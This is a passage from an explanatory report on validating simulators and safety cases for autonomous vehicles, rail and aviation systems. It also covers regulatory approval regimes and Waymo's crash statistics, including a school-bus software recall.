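O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimates are meaningful only if the traffic model is realistic. They trained the model's drivers to imitate vehicles in video of the same stretch of interstate. Engineers can check such a model against recordings not used to train it, comparing how closely cars follow each other, how often they change lanes and how hard they brake. But the recordings show people driving among other people, and people may behave differently around a driverless car, for example by cutting in more often if they expect it to give way.

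Simulated drivers can behave realistically in everyday traffic but not in rare situations, so a stricter check is whether they crash as often as real drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a safety test that an outside body could carry out without access to a car's software. It combines driving exercises with a crash rate estimated by importance sampling. In their simulation of Mcity, a test town at the University of Michigan, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a recorded rate of 3.00 in Michigan (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, Part II). The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor.

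This match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The traffic model is built to match real-world statistics for dangerous events, so the agreement may partly reflect how it was fitted. Liu and colleagues had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waits at traffic lights to compare with the simulation. Most importantly, a correct crash rate for simulated people does not show that the simulator reproduces a camera's errors. The assessment covers only the decisions of a car whose other systems work, not a network that fails to see a lorry.

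The tested system, a recent version of Autoware, passed 6 of 14 exercises. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79 per cent of cases. Its estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, a thousand times the human rate. Plain sampling could estimate a rate that high to a precision of 30 per cent in about 10,000 simulated miles, but would need about 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would measure a safe car.

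The earlier track study implies a very different crash rate for Autoware. If plain sampling would take 21 million tests at Mcity, the rate is between one and two crashes per million tests. Both figures may be right, because the two studies used different software versions, traffic models and driving tasks, but such an estimate applies only to the exact software and simulator that produced it.

### Replays, track tests and sensors

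Engineers can check a simulator by reproducing a recorded event, such as a near miss, with the same software in the simulated car and comparing its braking and steering with the recording. The replay is valid only while the simulated car stays close to the real one's path. If the simulated car brakes half a second earlier than the real one did, a recorded lorry behind it will still follow its original path and may hit it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. Engineers can give the lorry a simulated driver who reacts, but then they are partly testing their model of that driver.

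Engineers can compare the simulated car directly with the real one on a test track. Suppose the simulated motorway car brakes at 6 m/s² and the real one, on the same surface, at 5.5. With a half-second delay, the simulated car stops in 78 metres and the real one in 84. If a lorry is 80 metres ahead, the simulated car stops just in time, while the real car hits it at 24 km/h. An error of less than 10 per cent in the braking rate has changed the outcome. Because rare-event simulation concentrates on such borderline cases, the estimated crash rate can be much less accurate than the braking model.

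Liu and colleagues also tested real cars at Mcity to show that the method is practical on a track. One of them, a Tesla, passed the two exercises it attempted. Two exercises are too few to validate a simulated crash rate.

To check simulated camera images, engineers can photograph an obstacle on a track, build the same scene in the simulator and compare the network's outputs on the two images. The outputs matter more than how realistic the simulated image looks, because it can look unconvincing to a person and still produce the same output as the real one, or look perfect but lack the faint glare that makes the network fail. As with obstacles, showing that the outputs differ in fewer than one pair in 2,500 takes 7,500 varied pairs without a difference. Radar and lidar need their own comparisons, particularly in spray and near metal barriers.

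The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum on vehicle regulation, has published guidelines for assessing a simulator's credibility. They cover what the simulator can model, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and code are sound, whether its users are trained, and whether it suits the intended purpose. Manufacturers choose and justify the accuracy the simulator needs, compare its results with physical tests, estimate the remaining uncertainty, and state the conditions in which it is valid. A simulator might therefore be credible for cars cutting in on a dry motorway but not for debris on a wet one.

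### Simulators that generate their own scenes

Some developers now use neural networks to generate the simulated world. These networks, called world models, learn from recorded drives to predict what the sensors will measure next, given the car's steering and braking. The British company Wayve introduced one called GAIA-2 in 2025. Waymo announced its own in February 2026 and said it could generate both camera and lidar data, even for events its cars had never encountered, such as a tornado. The Straits Times reported that Baidu has launched a similar model for its robotaxis.

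Developers say these models could fill some of the gaps in a conventional simulator, where artists and programmers have to build each object. But a convincing video of a tornado doesn't show that a car's sensors would record a real one the same way. An outside assessor could hold back some recorded drives, have the world model continue each one from its first few seconds, and compare the driving network's responses to the generated and real versions. The assessor could also stage a few rare hazards on a track, such as a lorry on its side, and compare how often the network misses the real and generated ones.

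A world model can also share the driving network's blind spots, a common-cause failure that affects both the car and its test. If a company trains both on the same recordings, and these contain no cables hanging from bridges, the driving network may not recognise a cable and the world model may never generate one.

Engineers also need to know how often each generated event happens in reality. If they ask a world model for a thousand overturned lorries, it will generate them, but the request says nothing about how many are on the road. They have to take that frequency from traffic records. Suppose the motorway car would meet an overturned lorry once in 100,000 hours, and the network misses 2 per cent of the generated ones. If every miss is fatal, the rate is

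10⁻⁵ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

twice the target for all fatal crashes. If real lorries are harder to recognise than generated ones, and the network misses 10 per cent of them, the rate is ten times the target.

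## Write the safety case and obtain approval

By this stage the engineers of the motorway car have track tests, proofs, simulations and an estimated crash rate. None of these alone shows that the car meets its target of one fatal crash in 10 million hours. A safety case is a structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim that the system is safe for a stated use. An assessor should be able to find the step in the argument that depends on each test, and object to that step.

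### Claims, evidence and context

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. They divide the claim at the top into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a proof to support it. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw these trees, claims are called "goals", items of evidence are called "solutions", and a "strategy" describes how sub-goals support the goal above them. The diagram also shows the assumptions and the context in which a claim holds.

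The context can greatly restrict what a claim means. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a network that drives by camera and follows instructions in ordinary language. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context specifies that it runs in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The argument therefore supports no claim about safety on real streets, even if every step is sound.

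Sub-claims usually come from a hazard analysis. Yu and colleagues listed nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and asked what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. One branch of the safety case is meant to show that SimLingo rejects such instructions, and another that it accepts safe ones, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. The next step is to search the system's documents for evidence that supports each remaining goal. This is efficient, but a search for supporting evidence can easily miss evidence against the goal.

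In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work. Many engineers now write their doubts into the safety case as "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and keep them there until somebody has answered them.

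### A one-page case for the motorway car

The top claim for the invented car is that it causes at most 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour on motorways with a central barrier, at up to 100 km/h, outside roadworks and without snow or ice. The strategy is to divide fatal crashes by cause, as in the fault tree, and show that each cause stays within its share of that limit.

| Sub-claim (fatal crashes per hour) | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
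|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles: at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ | Network detected all 7,500 obstacles staged on a track; monitor caught all 300 errors that engineers provoked | Staged obstacles and provoked errors resemble real ones | Glare or spray may affect network and monitor together |
| Moving traffic: at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Rare-event simulation, compared with track tests | Simulated drivers behave like real ones | People may cut in more often on a driverless car |
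| Leaving the operating domain: at most 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Map and speed checks; tests with staged roadworks and heavy rain | Car notices unmapped roadworks in time | Roadworks can take many forms |
| Breakdowns: at most 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Component failure rates combined in a fault tree | Main and backup brakes fail independently | Water or a wiring fault may disable both |
| Unlisted hazards: at most 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Hazard reviews; test driving | Reviews missed very little | Direct evidence would take 300 million hours of driving |

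The table clearly shows that the last sub-claim has the least evidence. The sub-claim about stationary obstacles is easier to accept by mistake because it has two clean test results.

The car meets a stationary obstacle once in 100 hours. The tests suggest that the network misses at most one in 2,500 and that the monitor misses at most one in 100 of the network's errors, so the rate is

10⁻² × 1/2,500 × 1/100 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

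Suppose, however, that the engineers produced the 300 errors by deleting obstacles from the network's output on a clear day, when the monitor's lidar could easily detect every one. On a real motorway, the network will miss obstacles mainly when they are hard to see, for instance in low sun or spray, which can impair lidar too. If the monitor catches only 90 per cent of such errors, the rate rises to 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the target for all fatal crashes. If it catches half, the rate is 20 times the target.

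The engineers could respond to this objection by testing the lidar in the conditions where the network performs worst. Provoking another thousand errors on clear days would not answer it. Staging 300 obstacles in low sun, 300 in spray and 300 in both would take 90 hours at ten an hour. If the lidar detected every obstacle, the tests would support the 99 per cent catch rate in each of those conditions, but they would answer the objection only if those are the conditions in which the network fails. The company could also ban the car from driving in spray. The argument would then depend on the car detecting spray in time, so the doubt would apply to the sub-claim about leaving the operating domain.

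### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

An American standard, UL 4600, describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover. Koopman, who warned about heavy tails in road testing, led the drafting of the first edition, published in 2020. The standard lists many topics, from the maintenance of sensors to the car's behaviour after a crash, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It does not prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. The lists help developers avoid forgetting a topic, but a case can cover every topic and still rest on a false assumption, so UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal the mistake. For example, the motorway company could count the obstacles that the lidar detects and the network misses. If the network missed more than about one such obstacle per 250,000 hours of driving,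 it would be worse than the case assumes.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020, want each step of the argument to have sub-claims that together guarantee the claim above them. If something is missing, the safety case's writers have to add it as a claim of its own. The motorway case needs a claim that its five causes cover every fatal crash and that the same crash rates apply throughout the operating domain. The writers then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and either refute each one or change the case. They stop when they can think of no credible new information that would alter the decision.

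Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A network that misses one obstacle in 25,000 has a 74 per cent chance of detecting all 7,500 on the track, while one that misses one in 1,000 has a chance of about 0.06 per cent. Detecting all 7,500 is therefore about 1,300 times as likely with the better network. A certificate for following a documented development process is much weaker evidence, because the developers of a poor network could easily have one too.

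### The dispute over confidence numbers

A claimed crash rate is hard to use without some idea of how likely the claim is to be wrong. Suppose the engineers are 99 per cent confident in the motorway case, and that if it is wrong the car has a fatal crash every 100,000 hours. The remaining 1 per cent adds

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

to the expected rate, as much as the whole target. This is the best reason for putting a number on confidence, since whoever approves the car accepts that extra risk whether or not anybody has calculated it.

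Opponents doubt that anyone can reliably calculate confidence in a whole argument. Suppose the top claim depends on five sub-claims, and the engineers are 95 per cent confident in each. Adding the doubts gives a confidence of at least 75 per cent that all five are true. Multiplying the confidences gives 77 per cent, but only if the doubts are independent. Averaging them gives 95 per cent, and would still give 76 per cent if the engineers had no confidence in one of the sub-claims, even though the top claim needs all five. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published methods in 2016 and showed that they could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anybody used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

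Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position. They check an argument's logic first and calculate probabilities only if it passes. This seems sensible, but the inputs can still differ in quality. The 95 per cent confidence in the track result comes from counting obstacles, whereas a figure of 95 per cent for "the reviews missed very little" would be somebody's opinion. Multiplying the two would make the opinion look like a measurement.

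### Statistics for one component at a time

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use statistics only for individual components. They judge that complete statistical evidence for a whole driving system usually can't be obtained, and that a single model of all its dependencies would be fragile. They observe that safety cases in industry calculate figures for selected components and argue the rest in words.

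Their method divides the operating domain into situations. Rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night make eight. Engineers count a component's successes and failures in each situation, for example in "shadow mode", where a network runs in the car without controlling it. They record how far the evidence supports the claim that the component is safe, how far it contradicts the claim, and how much remains uncertain. With *r* successes and *s* failures, and no preference at the start, the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2) and the expected failure probability is

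(*s* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The car's data may not show for certain whether it was raining. If the estimated probability of rain is 70 per cent, the encounter counts as 0.7 of an encounter in rain and 0.3 of one in dry weather.

The motorway network detected all 7,500 staged obstacles, which gives an expected failure probability of one in 7,502 if all the tests are counted together. But suppose 75 of the obstacles, or 1 per cent, stood in low sun on a wet road. Counted separately, these have an expected failure probability of one in 77, and the others have one of one in 7,427. Weighting each probability by how often its conditions occur gives an overall figure of about one in 3,800. About half of that comes from the 1 per cent of encounters with the least evidence, so the engineers know to test those conditions next.

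The figure also depends on how finely the engineers divide the domain. If they split the same 7,500 successes equally among eight equally common situations, the expected failure probability rises to about one in 940 for the same network. Dividing the domain too coarsely can hide a weakness, while too many divisions make the figure depend mostly on the starting assumption. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to detect people and vehicles in driving images, and report that a single overall figure hid both weak spots and gaps in the data.

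The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation. Herd and colleagues leave the combination of several components to future work. This is the hard part for the motorway car, because good separate estimates for the network and the monitor do not show how often both miss the same obstacle.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity on a runway

Aviation researchers have tried to write an argument that would carry a network to the highest assurance level. Paul and colleagues did this for their hypothetical runway system. They used three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. Holloway, one of the two NASA critics of confidence numbers, set out the definitions:

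- **Intent:** the documented behaviour is a correct and complete statement of the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as documented under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the documented behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

To establish intent, engineers must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. They must show much the same for the training data, which replace the lowest-level requirements. A filter must also stop the network from processing images unlike those data. To establish correctness, engineers test the network once after training and again on the aircraft's computer, with data not used to develop it.

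Innocuity is the most difficult, because engineers cannot point to the unneeded part of a neural network as they can with ordinary code. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the engineers to list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and to write a requirement against each. Some of these requirements apply to other equipment. For example, one requires the flight management system to compare the three camera channels. Once every listed failure has a requirement against it, the engineers conclude that no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

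That conclusion depends on the list being complete, and Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for a real-world system. The comparison of channels can also miss an error that two networks share. The innocuity argument relies only on the existence of a requirement for that comparison. Other engineers have to show separately, by conventional standards, that the flight management system meets the requirement.

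The argument similarly assumes that images are processed the same way in flight as in testing. Before an image reaches the network, other software crops it, removes the colour and reduces it to 8 by 16 pixels. If that software behaved differently in flight, the evidence for correctness would no longer apply. Paul and colleagues noticed this while working on the runway example and added the assumption to the case. They had developed the earlier version on a level D function, whose failure had only minor consequences.

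The argument does not provide a failure probability for the network, though one seems necessary for a catastrophic hazard with a limit of 10⁻⁹. Paul and colleagues say that several difficult questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously test whether such arguments work. The FAA sponsored and published their report, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

### Approval in the air

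An aircraft needs approval before it enters service, but neither Europe nor the United States has settled rules yet for approving learned functions. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems and amends the basic aviation regulation to extend those requirements to aircraft.

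EASA's separate concept paper describes the evidence in more detail. It sorts systems by how much a person is involved. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. The March 2024 issue covered the first two levels, and Proposed Issue 03 of June 2026 adds the third. These levels are independent of the assurance levels A to D, so a system that is simple to supervise can still have catastrophic failures.

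In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals. It suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants, such as what the system should not be used for and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A safety case that names the pilot as the safeguard therefore needs evidence that the pilot would notice the error and have time to correct it.

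The FAA works case by case. It expects its existing regulations to suffice, since they require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable, however the developers built it. No accepted way to show this for a network exists yet, so the FAA and each applicant agree on one in "issue papers" written for the project. This suits a technology with few precedents, and the FAA can apply what it learns to the next project. But applicants cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough, and the FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier to the market.

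The FAA wants the first projects to be ones where failure does little harm, such as small uncrewed aircraft. It says level D may be appropriate on these aircraft even for a system that could lead to loss of control, because nobody is on board.

Both regulators could refer to a common industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which a joint committee has been developing since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft limited to supervised learning, frozen networks and functions up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard for functions that the hazard assessment places at a higher level. The first ballot at SAE, the American body, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish the standard in June 2026.

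The target date has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's working-group web page, *WG-114*, which lists the standard as a draft. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due on 30 June 2027, and a later issue of the standard is meant to cover it. The first issue would therefore exclude a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, even for a minor function. It would also exclude the runway system, and there is not yet a standard under which that system's safety argument could be approved.

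### Approval on the road

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal regulator has to approve a model before sale. The standards cover features like brakes, lamps and crash protection, but not whether an automated system drives safely. A company can therefore sell a conventional car with a learned controller without giving the federal government a safety case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act later if it finds a safety defect, and some states, such as California, require permits.

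The limits of self-certification became clear in 2022, when Amazon's subsidiary Zoox certified its own robotaxi, which had no steering wheel or pedals, although other companies with such designs had asked for exemptions. NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain the basis for its certification, and closed the inquiry after granting the vehicles an exemption for demonstrations.

On 30 July 2026 the regulator announced that Zoox could also use the robotaxi commercially. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028 because it judged the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Carrier Management (2026). It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where the vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States. It also needs permission from the states.

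The comparison with a compliant vehicle covers windscreens, mirrors, brakes and passenger protection. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that Zoox's systems exceeded what the waived standards require, but he treated driving quality as a separate matter that the agency still wanted to check. The agency checks it through "operational authorizations". According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a manufacturer starts under an initial authorization and can ask for a wider one as its technology matures. The authorization is thus a form of operating domain that the regulator enlarges in steps.

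The exemption allows too little driving to measure a very low crash rate. If Zoox deployed every permitted vehicle at the start of each year, and each drove ten hours a day, the fleet would drive about 27 million hours by July 2028. The motorway example needs 30 million hours without a fatal crash, all with the same software.

NHTSA is also working on the first federal standards for automated driving. A consortium will gather data for them in a three-year, $5 million project called ASCEND, according to Hunton (2026). Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, before the project is due to end. According to an earlier government agenda quoted by Sidley, tests of a car's driving skills would be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such tests could exclude cars that cannot cope with common situations, but they could not establish a rate of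 one fatal crash in 10 million hours. Developers could also train a network to pass a published test. Until there are standards, NHTSA intends to rely on its powers over defects, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

Most other large car markets require approval before sale. Under the United Nations system, a national authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. The UNECE forum drafted a regulation on automated driving for adoption in 2026. The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system and to present a safety case. The authority audits both, has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads, and receives reports on vehicles in service. A parallel text serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

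Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company must take responsibility for ensuring it continues to do so. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The government planned to offer permits for small passenger services from spring 2026 and have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

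China approves automated driving through pilot programmes. Four government bodies invited manufacturers to apply in November 2023. In December 2025, the industry ministry cleared the first two car models with a system that drives by itself but may ask the driver to take over. One model may use the system at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both only on named roads. Robotaxis operate under permits from individual cities.

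The company behind the motorway car would therefore face very different requirements depending on where it sold the car. In the United States it could keep the steering wheel and pedals, self-certify the car and concentrate on state permits. Under the United Nations regulation it would have to defend the claim about the monitor before selling any cars. In China it might get approval for one motorway, with a lower speed limit. These limits would reduce the stopping distance and the variety of obstacles, making the claim easier to support, but the results would not automatically apply to another motorway.

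### Approval on the railway

Railways had safety cases long before driverless cars did. The European standard EN 50126 covers a system from first concept to removal from service, and links each stage to the hazards and their tolerable rates. Two companion standards cover software (EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023) and electronic signalling (EN 50129). Under EN 50129, a safety case contains a definition of the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion.

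Engineers can reuse arguments because one safety case can refer to another. They write one case for a generic product, such as an obstacle detector, another for its use on a class of trains, and a third for a particular line. The third case has to show that the line meets the conditions stated in the other two. For a learned detector, much of the argument would depend on these conditions. If the developers trained it on data from northern Germany, the case for a line in the Alps would need evidence about tunnels, snow and rock falls. After retraining the detector, engineers have to revise the product case and check every case that refers to it.

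An assessor independent of the project examines the argument. For a significant change to the European railway, an independent body also checks how the company identified and controlled the risks. A new type of train needs authorisation from the European Union Agency for Railways or a national authority. Independent assessors are less likely to assume from the start that a system is safe, but an assessor who knows signalling may have little experience of neural networks.

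The German project safe.trAIn tried to fit learned obstacle detection into this system. Its researchers began with a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor robustness and unrepresentative data. For each weakness, engineers choose a measure and a limit, reduce the weakness until it is within the limit, and include the result in the safety case. The project also proposed a development process in which engineers renew the evidence each time they update the network. A list of weaknesses is easier to assess than a general claim that the network is good, but like any list of hazards, it covers only what somebody has thought of.

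The assessor still has to know how many obstacles the detector may miss. Suppose a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and that hitting it could kill many people. If the European limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for technical failures applies to the detector, it may miss one obstacle in 100,000. Engineers may instead compare the train with an existing one that has a driver. If the driver overlooks one obstacle in 100, the detector could do the same and the new train would still be as safe as the one it replaces. That is a thousand times as many misses as the numerical limit allows. The encounter rate and the driver's miss rate are invented, but the choice of criterion could decide whether a learned detector can be approved.

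## Check the argument against service experience

Engineers write a safety case before a vehicle enters service, so parts of it are predictions. The vehicle's service record later begins to show which were wrong. Developers usually release vehicles in stages to limit the harm from a wrong prediction.

### Release in stages

At first a test driver sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. A small fleet then drives without one, on easy roads and at lower speeds, and the company adds roads, weather and speed later. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and another for stepping back. The company should set both before the stage starts, when it has less reason to bend them. An invented plan for the motorway car could look like this:

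| Fleet and conditions | Move on after | Step back if |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cars with test drivers, whole operating domain | 300,000 hours in which no driver had to prevent a serious crash | A driver has to prevent one (restart the count) |
| 50 driverless cars, one motorway, dry days, 80 km/h | 300,000 hours without a serious crash | A car enters roadworks without noticing |
| 200 driverless cars, same motorway, 100 km/h | 1 million hours without a serious crash | A car enters roadworks without noticing |
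| 1,000 driverless cars, whole operating domain | – | The network misses 16 or more obstacles in 2.5 million hours |

At 80 km/h the car stops in 52 metres instead of 78, so it has more room to recover from a late detection.

None of these counts is enough to show that the safety target has been met. With 95 per cent confidence, 300,000 hours without a serious crash show only that the car has fewer than one such crash per 100,000 hours. At that rate, there would be ten serious crashes in the million hours at 100 km/h. The safety case therefore still has to justify each step, and the counts serve only as a check that it is not badly wrong.

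The last condition in the table tests the safety case's assumption that the network misses one obstacle per 250,000 hours, or ten in 2.5 million. If that rate is right, there is a 5 per cent chance of 16 or more misses in 2.5 million hours. If the network misses obstacles twice as often, the chance is 84 per cent. A thousand cars would need about 15 weeks to drive that many hours. The misses can be counted without anyone being hurt, because the lidar detects the obstacles that the network missed.

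Waymo's expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On faster roads, its cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo worked on a remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026), which in effect narrowed the operating domain.

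The larger a fleet grows, the more harm a fault can do before anyone notices it. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to add 200 by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. If a new fault takes a month to notice, 30,000 trucks will drive 150 times as far with it as 200 would.

### Waymo's record on city streets

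Waymo has the largest record of driverless service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

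| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| – between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| – one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| – with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| – with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
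| – with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimated reduction. If the human figure of 58 is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the true reduction is 85 to 99 per cent. For all injury crashes, the interval is narrower, at about 79 to 85 per cent. Rear-end crashes showed the smallest reduction and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference (nine against 13) was not statistically significant.

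Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. A peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers the first 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the total. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer figures use the same methods, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crash lists so others can repeat the calculation. In a separate study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer liability claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

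The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so most of the reduction does not depend on it. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious injuries in this way, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they should.

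Waymo's injury crash rate differs much less between San Francisco and Los Angeles than the human rate does, so the percentage reduction in each city depends heavily on the local human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 6.71, a reduction of 90 per cent. In Los Angeles, the figures were 0.86 and 2.49, a reduction of 65 per cent.

### Criticisms of the comparison

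According to Land Line, Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. The count is high partly because Waymo drives so much and must report even very minor contacts. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

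The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. Waymo replies that the precision of its comparison with human drivers depends on its own miles and on the size of the difference, not on how far everybody else drives. This is right for injuries, but the objection stands for deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

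Another objection is that a robotaxi driving empty has no occupants to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether the car is occupied, fell by about as much as injuries. The 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is stronger evidence, because a pedestrian can be injured whether or not the robotaxi is occupied.

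Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's record comes from a narrow setting, pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison excludes freeways, so it provides limited evidence about the motorway car. It also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so if a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, neither Waymo's figures nor the human benchmark includes the death.

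### When a record without deaths means something

Suppose that human drivers cause 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly more than the American estimate for 2024. Over 200 million miles, a fleet no safer than they are would be expected to cause 2.5 deaths. The chance that it causes none is

e^(−2.52) = 0.08.

A fleet no safer than human drivers therefore has an 8 per cent chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. This calculation is hypothetical, since Waymo's three serious crashes may include fatal ones.

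| Miles driven | Expected deaths at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | Chance of none at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.3 | 28% | 53% |
| 200 million | 2.5 | 8% | 28% |
| 300 million | 3.8 | 2% | 15% |
| 500 million | 6.3 | 0.2% | 4% |

The last column shows that even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would be unlikely to drive 500 million miles without causing a death. One death in 200 million miles would be very weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the human death rate has a 28 per cent chance of causing one death or none over that distance.

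Comparing a company's record with the national rate can also mislead because the national rate counts deaths, while a company usually counts crashes involving its vehicles. An American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and counts on each driver's record. If that average held for fatal crashes and each killed one person, a fleet at the human rate would be involved in about 4.5 fatal crashes over 200 million miles, and the chance of none would be only 1 per cent. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

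The motorway target is far stricter, at one fatal crash per billion kilometres. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are about 437 million kilometres, and a car that exactly met the target would have a 65 per cent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On 20 August 2025 Waymo finished a software release with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had stopped correctly as blocking the bus and make it drive on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

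Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September and later traced the first known case to 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, and found the fault. The company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

By releasing the software, Waymo accepted the claim that better predictions would not disrupt a feature that had worked before. Each part may well have worked correctly, but the fault lay in how the parts interacted, and tests of individual parts can easily miss such faults.

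NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after one such incident. Because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) inferred that there had probably been others. Austin's school district counted 19 and asked Waymo to stop operating around school times. In November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so.

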